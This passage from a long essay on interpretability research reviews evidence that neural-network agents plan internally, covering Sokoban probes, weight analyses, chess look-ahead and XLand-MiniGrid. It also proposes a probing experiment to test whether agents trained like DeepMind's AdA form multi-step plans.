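This should make the network represent the square as having value $k$. The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" on the squares of the short route and a direction on one square at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route.

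| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights of a similar size succeeded fairly often, though results varied a lot between sets, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the short route in any way. The trained weights did far better in most cases. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the network filled in the rest of the long route after they marked its first square, and the agent followed this new plan.

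When the researchers did not write "never" along the short route, success fell much further for the agent's own path than for the box's. The network may therefore plan the two in different ways.

In a final set of 200 levels, again with a trap at the entrance to a corridor, the agent failed every time unless it had extra steps to compute. The researchers then gave it no extra steps but wrote one arrow into its memory, showing the agent stepping into the corridor. With that arrow, the agent often moved the first box out of the way and solved the level. Backward search would have produced the same arrow given enough time to reach the entrance. This experiment links the extra steps, the plan and the agent's success more directly than any of the others.

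The agent's plans and the benefit of waiting also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues tested the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. It began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could decode its plans well.

They found similar signs of planning in other networks. A DRC with nine layers and a single tick needed more steps to form its plans and represented them clearly only in some of its later layers. A network of 24 blocks with no memory seemed to build its plan from block to block within a single pass. Its planned routes for the boxes became clearer until about the tenth block, and its planned path for itself until about the sixteenth. So a network doesn't need to repeat its computation to plan, although AdA's memory has only six blocks. The team also has preliminary results for a DRC in a simplified Pac-Man, but leaves open whether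 a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### How the network builds its plan

Probes can show that a plan is present but not how the network produces it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another agent with three layers and three ticks. The benefit of extra time before acting emerged within 70 million steps of training, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. The trained agent often paused without being forced to, and its plan changed faster during these pauses, so it had apparently learned to take extra time when it needed it.

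Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced much of the procedure in the weights of this network. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square on the board. Of these 96 channels, 59 hold information about future routes, and the researchers call them path channels. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Path channels can be read without a trained probe.

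To check whether the network needs the path channels, the researchers erased what those channels had carried over from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels instead, and by 41.3% when they erased 37 path channels chosen at random.

The path channels also partly explain how the agent represents the order of its moves. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a short-term channel holds the next push and a long-term channel holds the later one. After the first box passes through, the later push moves into a short-term channel.

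The procedure that builds these routes has four parts:

1. The network marks squares next to boxes, targets and the agent as possible starts or ends of a route.
2. Small sets of weights extend each route, mostly in a straight line. Others add turns, but more weakly, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These stop a route from growing, and they can also spread back along it and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
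4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the last part on a level with two equally good routes for a box. Normally, one route soon suppressed the other. When they removed the weights that let the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

They also used what they had learned to get the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent succeeded because longer routes no longer faded. This would be hard to explain if they had misunderstood what those weights do.

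This confirms the main claims of Bush and colleagues, including the search from both ends, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other networks. The findings also correct the earlier account in some respects, showing that the probes had drawn partly on channels that merely accompany the plan. Changing the box-movement channels directly made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when using probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%.

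The bigger correction is that this network doesn't measure the length of its routes. A conventional planner would give longer routes a lower value, because each step in Sokoban slightly reduces the agent's reward. This network usually picks the shorter route because routes grow at a limited speed, so a short one connects a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

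### Is this search or a set of rules?

Each part of the procedure is a simple rule about neighbouring squares, but together the rules can build a longer plan. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a straight row and its target is square 6. If a square has an arrow and the next square is free, one rule puts an arrow on the next square too. Another rule does the same backwards from the target. Squares 1 and 5 start with arrows. After one round, squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 have arrows, and after two rounds the routes meet at square 3. The network now holds a plan of five pushes.

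Using a table of entries about neighbouring squares doesn't make the agent a mere table machine, since programs that everyone accepts as search use such tables too. Breadth-first search, a standard method, marks the squares one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It finds the shortest route without comparing lengths, because the shortest route reaches the goal first. Any search consists of small operations that aren't searches themselves. Whether they add up to a search depends on what the intermediate results stand for and how the program uses them.

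In the Sokoban network, the intermediate results represent pushes the agent hasn't made and may never make. The network extends them according to where a push would take the box, drops them when they run into an obstacle, and sometimes holds two alternatives until it selects one. A learned rule, in the sense used for the table machine, does none of this when it acts.

It is less clear how well the network compares its alternatives, as internal search requires. It does so in a limited way, since a route that reaches a target gets stronger and one that hits a wall gets weaker. But the comparison happens square by square, and small biases in the weights decide ties. Nothing in the account suggests that the network predicts how the whole board would look after each plan and rates the result, as a chess program might.

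Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. They argue that the network uses a partial model of how the game works and something like a value function to pursue a goal. This is reasonable if optimization can be local and approximate. A reader who reserves "optimizer" for systems that score complete outcomes would call the network a planner but not an optimizer, even if they agreed with Taufeeque and colleagues on every fact about its weights.

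So the line between search and rules isn't sharp, but we can still ask how many steps ahead an agent plans, whether it considers alternatives, and whether it drops one because it predicts a bad result. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the Sokoban findings into separate claims: the agent's representations predict several future steps and not just the next action, the agent revises a plan that is infeasible or inferior, and it can extend several partial plans in parallel. An agent could do some of these things and not others.

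### Chess and mazes

The evidence from chess is less complete. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied how the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, chooses a move without external search (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They selected puzzles whose single best line of play is hard to find without considering later moves. They then replaced part of the network's activity with activity from another position and measured how its output changed, a method called activation patching. Patching had an unusually large effect at the squares that pieces would move to later in the best line. The network was therefore using information about future moves to choose its present one.

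Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search, because they examined only one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares several. They also don't describe how the look-ahead works, and they note that chess may favour it more than most tasks do.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

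A network that looks ahead may still not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override it. A single network can therefore contain both look-ahead and learned preferences that override it in some positions, so evidence of planning in one situation doesn't establish what controls the agent in another.

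The maze-solving agent in *Searching for Goals*, which trained on generated mazes, shows how an intervention can succeed without providing much evidence of planning. If the feature researchers alter is the goal's location, a planner would work out a route to the new location, but an agent with a rule for heading towards the goal would go there too. Bush and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by changing only the route and leaving the boxes and targets alone.

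### What each kind of evidence contributed

The Sokoban case is convincing because each kind of evidence answers a doubt that another leaves open.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Better play after waiting | The agent goes on computing something useful | Whether the computation concerns future actions |
| Probes for future moves and pushes | The network represents what the agent will do many steps ahead | Whether the agent uses this information |
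| Plans that change from tick to tick | The network revises routes that wouldn't work | Whether the revision affects behaviour, and how it happens |
| Interventions on the route | The plan helps to determine what the agent does | How the network arrived at the plan |
| Analysis of the weights | The network extends, erases and selects routes | How much of this carries over to other tasks |

The interventions are the strongest evidence, but they depended on the probes, and the probes depended on a good guess about what to look for. Sokoban made guessing easier because the whole board is visible and the network's memory has the same layout. Even so, one reasonable guess, that the agent represents its plan as a list of upcoming moves, was wrong. If Bush and colleagues had looked only for such a list, they would have found very little and might have concluded that an agent which does plan was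 merely following rules.

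## Why is there no such evidence for XLand agents, and what test would supply it?

As of October 2026, arXiv appears to hold no study that looks for planning inside AdA or the 2021 agent, or inside any agent trained in a similar space of tasks. Such a study may exist elsewhere, for example on a forum, and DeepMind may have done the work without publishing it. The closest study is still Stooke and colleagues' map of the 2021 agent's activity, which didn't cover its future actions. Researchers outside DeepMind seem to have had no XLand agent to examine, so the lack of studies isn't evidence against planning.

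Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) write in *XLand-MiniGrid* that the XLand environment isn't publicly available. The website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* offers videos of AdA, but its text doesn't mention any code, weights or environment to download. An outside team would therefore have to rebuild XLand and train its own agent, which might not resemble the original. DeepMind trained the teacher for about one week and AdA for about four on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and AdA still hadn't converged.

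DeepMind's own researchers presumably have the weights and the simulator, but they would face several other difficulties.

### Why the Sokoban method doesn't carry over easily

Size is probably the least important of these reasons. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) is an exploratory study of the inner workings of VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million weights. The single-agent version of AdA isn't much larger, at 353 million.

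The layout of AdA's network is a bigger problem. In the Sokoban agent, each layer stores 32 numbers for each square, so Bush and colleagues knew where to look for a plan about that square. AdA's network reduces each image from 20,736 numbers to 256, then merges them with the goal, the rules and everything else into a single list of 1,536. No part of this list belongs to a particular place in the world, so researchers would have to probe the whole list to find out whether AdA intends to take the ramp on the left. They would also have to decide whether to describe the ramp by its position in the world or by its direction from AdA, which changes whenever AdA turns.

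A linear probe that chooses among ten answers would need about 15,000 weights to read this list, compared with 160 for the smallest Sokoban probe. A larger probe can more easily pick up coincidences in its training data. AdA's six blocks also store 300 earlier states each, or about 2.8 million numbers in total, and a plan could be spread across many of them. The memory that Bush and colleagues probed contained 6,144 numbers. According to *Interpretability in Action*, methods for interpreting image networks often don't work on reinforcement learning agents that take images as input.

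In XLand, a sensible plan may also depend on information the agent has yet to find. In Sokoban, an agent that plans can know its route from the start, so Bush and colleagues could label each square by what the agent later did there.

In the hand-authored task "Two doors", for example, the goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and the player has time to reach only one of them in each trial. A good plan is to look behind one and, if the goal object isn't there, go to the other in the next trial. An agent with this plan will act differently in the second trial depending on what it finds in the first, so researchers who label the plan by the agent's later actions will give the same plan two different labels.

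Sometimes the network may contain no decision to read before AdA starts moving. In "3 spheres jumbled", holding one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the player can reach only one sphere in a ten-second trial. The best policy in the first trial is to choose at random. AdA picks each action partly by chance, so its network might not settle on a sphere until AdA has started moving towards one.

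Finally, researchers have no agreed list of concepts to look for in XLand agents. Bush and colleagues could reason that a plan in Sokoban would be about individual squares, because what happens on a square depends on its neighbours. A plan in XLand might be about the next object to pick up, the next pair to combine, a route, or a part of the world to explore.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) gives some reason for optimism. It describes a six-layer Transformer trained on examples of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The examples didn't state the subgoals, but linear probes could partly read them from the network, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers. This isn't yet evidence of planning, since an agent can have a current subgoal without a sequence of later ones. The probes also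 did worse on versions of the network trained for more than 100,000 steps, so whether a probe fails may depend on when in training researchers apply it.

### What the open substitutes can tell us

Nikulin and colleagues built XLand-MiniGrid, a free grid world with goals and production rules like those of XLand 2.0, so that researchers without DeepMind's resources could train adaptive agents. In one task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns them into a red circle, and then put the red circle next to a green circle. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, it can no longer solve the task in that trial.

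| | XLand 2.0, with AdA | XLand-MiniGrid, with Nikulin and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|
| View | First-person colour image | Types and colours of nearby tiles |
| Goal | Visible | Hidden |
| Production rules | Visible, partly hidden or hidden | Hidden |
| Objects in a new trial | Back in their old places | In new random places |
| Movement of objects | They can roll, fall and collide | They stay where the agent puts them |
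| Memory | Six-block Transformer-XL | GRU |

The random placement is useful for studying planning because an agent in XLand-MiniGrid has to remember which objects to combine and then find them again, whereas AdA might improve in later trials by repeating its earlier movements. But the grid world has nothing like the pyramid without a ramp, so it can't help us understand the 2021 agent's use of objects as tools.

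Training takes little compute on small grids with the simplest tasks, where Nikulin and colleagues' agent trained at nearly a million steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 100 billion steps that AdA trained for would take a little over a day. But the agent was far from optimal, and on the hardest set of tasks it remained so after a trillion steps. It also did much worse on types of goal that the team had left out of training. Simpler tasks that an agent can master would suit a study of planning better, because an agent that rarely completes a chain of rules may not have learned to plan one.

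The dataset *XLand-100B* is less suitable than its name suggests. It contains the learning histories of agents in 28,876 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, each with a single room and at most nine rules. Each history shows an agent practising one task while its weights change, so the agent did not have to work out new rules from memory alone, the way AdA does.

In Algorithm Distillation, researchers train a second agent to copy these histories. On new tasks without production rules, such an agent's average reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. The agents that produced the histories ended at about 0.92 on their own tasks. The copying agent also struggled as the chains of rules got longer, even on tasks from its training data. Fang and Rajan instead trained a Transformer to predict the best action, which failed even on the simplest tasks. If researchers found a plan in one of these agents,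 they would also have to ask whether it came from imitating other agents. AdA copied a teacher early in training but otherwise learned from reward.

Two later projects also train agents in XLand-MiniGrid, but give them help that would complicate a search for learned planning. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to write reward machines, which divide a task into stages and reward progress through them. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the exact sequence of subgoals that solves each task and turns it into text descriptions for an additional training task. Any subgoals found inside either agent might therefore have come from the designers. The computed subgoal sequences would still be useful for checking probes.

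*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to the missing study. It examines a small trained agent in the Game of Hidden Rules, which moves objects into buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. The researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They ask whether the agent uses its past moves to act as if it had inferred the current rule. That is an important part of what AdA seems to do, but an agent can infer a rule without using it to plan a sequence of actions.

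Finding planning in a larger or newer agent would show that some training can produce it, but not whether XLand's training does. A small agent trained on tasks with hidden production rules would be closer to AdA in its training, although much further from it in size.

### A test on a small agent

Researchers could train an agent from scratch in XLand-MiniGrid, using reward alone. The agent should see the goal, as AdA did, but not the production rules. An agent with a GRU would be the simplest to study, because a GRU's memory is a single list of numbers. Training a second agent with a small six-block Transformer-XL would help show whether AdA's type of memory makes a difference.

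The agent shouldn't be able to succeed by repeating a sequence that worked before. XLand-MiniGrid allows goals and objects to change between trials, so each episode could teach the steps separately:

1. In the first trial, the agent can discover that a blue pyramid and a purple square make a red circle.
2. In the second, the world already contains a red circle, and the agent can discover that it makes a yellow key when placed next to a green circle.
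3. In the third, the goal is to hold a yellow key, but there is no red circle. The agent has to make one first.

The agent would train on many episodes of this kind with different objects and rules, and researchers would test it on new combinations. By the start of the third trial, it would have seen both steps but never carried them out in order. As in the earlier example with the slab and the ball, it could work backwards from the goal or follow a learned rule for two-step recipes, so success alone wouldn't show which it had done.

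To look for a plan, the researchers would probe the agent's memory at the start of the third trial, before it moves, for the next pair it will combine, the object this pair will produce, and the pair after that. They could collect far more data than they need, since Bush and colleagues trained their probes on only 3,000 episodes.

Probing for the later pair and the intermediate product would be more informative than probing for the next pair, because a learned rule would also select the next pair. The researchers should compare these probes with probes given only the current view, or only a list of the pairs tried so far and their results. They should also probe an untrained network, which may retain enough of its history for a probe to compute the answer.

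The first trial is a useful check because the agent can't yet know what the pyramid and square will make. If a probe predicts the red circle in that trial better than the general pattern of the tasks allows, the experiment must be flawed.

Testing the probe on the agent's mistakes would also help. When the agent is about to combine the wrong pair, the probe should find that pair in its memory if the memory contains the agent's own plan. If the probe finds the correct pair instead, the network may represent the solution without using it to choose its next move.

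Suppose the agent has learned two ways to make the red circle, and the researchers disable one of them without warning, so that when the agent puts the pyramid next to the square, nothing happens. If the agent plans, the predicted first step should change to the other way of making the red circle, while the later step, combining the red circle with the green one, should stay the same. If there is no other way to make the red circle, the prediction of the later step should weaken too. An agent that just moves on to an untried pair would not be expected to show this pattern.

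The researchers could then make the agent repeat an action that leaves its view unchanged and check whether the predicted sequence becomes more accurate, as the Sokoban agent's plans did.

Researchers could make the agent head for a different pair by writing that pair into its memory, but this would also work on an agent that follows a learned rule. A more revealing test would change what the agent expects a pair to produce.

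Suppose the agent can make the red circle from either of two pairs of objects and usually uses the quicker pair. The researchers alter its memory so that the quicker pair appears to make a white square. They don't change the goal, the world or the agent's record of which pairs earned reward. If the agent chooses its first step because of where it leads, it should switch to the slower pair.

Researchers should also make random changes of the same size. When Bush and colleagues did this for the Sokoban agent's path, the success rates of their five random sets had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points in every layer. A convincing comparison would need many more sets.

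As a control, the researchers could write a program that repeats pairs that worked and otherwise tries the nearest untried pair. They would then train a network with the same design as the agent's to copy this program, and apply the same probes and changes to it. For a fair comparison, they should look at moments when this network and the agent go on to choose the same pair. If the network appears to plan as much as the agent does, the test is picking up something other than planning.

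Researchers also need to test their probes on a network that they know contains a plan. They could train one that receives the correct sequence of steps as an extra input and needs that sequence to succeed. If the probes can't find the sequence there, they are unlikely to find a plan that a network has worked out for itself. A network trained to copy a planner wouldn't be a reliable test, because it might learn the planner's choices without its calculations.

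### How to read the results

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The probes find only the next pair, and do no better than on the rule-copying network | No evidence of planning |
| The probes find later pairs and products, but altering them has no effect | The network predicts what will happen, but may not use the prediction to choose |
| Altering the next pair changes the agent's choice, but altering its expected product does not | The agent may follow a learned rule |
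| Predicted sequences change sensibly after a failure, and altering an expected product changes the first step | The agent plans |
| The network also holds both ways of making the red circle and selects one by its predicted result | The agent carries out an internal search |

A positive result would be much stronger evidence than a negative one. To use made-up numbers, suppose the test would come out positive for 60% of agents that plan and 5% of agents that don't. If we initially put the probability of planning at 50%, a positive result would raise it to about 92%, while a negative result would lower it only to about 30%.

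The test could miss planning for several reasons. The agent might plan which places to visit instead of which pairs to combine, or store its plan in a form that a linear probe can't read. It might also work out the useful sequence at the end of the second trial, as soon as it discovers how to make the key, then retrieve it in the third. Fang and Rajan's maze-solving network did something similar. Researchers should therefore probe the memory throughout the episode.

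We would learn even less about AdA from a negative result. A small agent in a simple grid world might need only a few rules, while a larger agent with more varied tasks might learn to plan. The reverse is also possible, because a small network may be unable to store all the rules it needs and may do better with a compact search. A positive result would show that training with hidden production rules can produce planning, and if the Transformer-XL agent also planned, that would show six blocks are enough for a short plan. We would then have more reason to suspect that AdA plans, but we would still have to examine its internals to find out.

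DeepMind could do this with tasks it already has. In "Crafting tree, all rules visible", AdA has to trigger several rules in order and can see them all from the start. The researchers could therefore look for the whole sequence before AdA moves, if they also gave their comparison probe the visible rules. "Crafting tree, hidden shortcut" is the same task with an extra hidden rule that allows a faster solution. If AdA plans, the predicted sequence should get shorter after AdA discovers the shortcut and before it uses it again.

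The "Same signature" tasks would be good for interventions because they differ only in their hidden rules. Once AdA had learned the rules of two of these tasks, researchers could take what it had stored about a rule in one task and transfer it to the other. They could then see whether AdA changed only the step that used this rule or reorganised the whole sequence around it.
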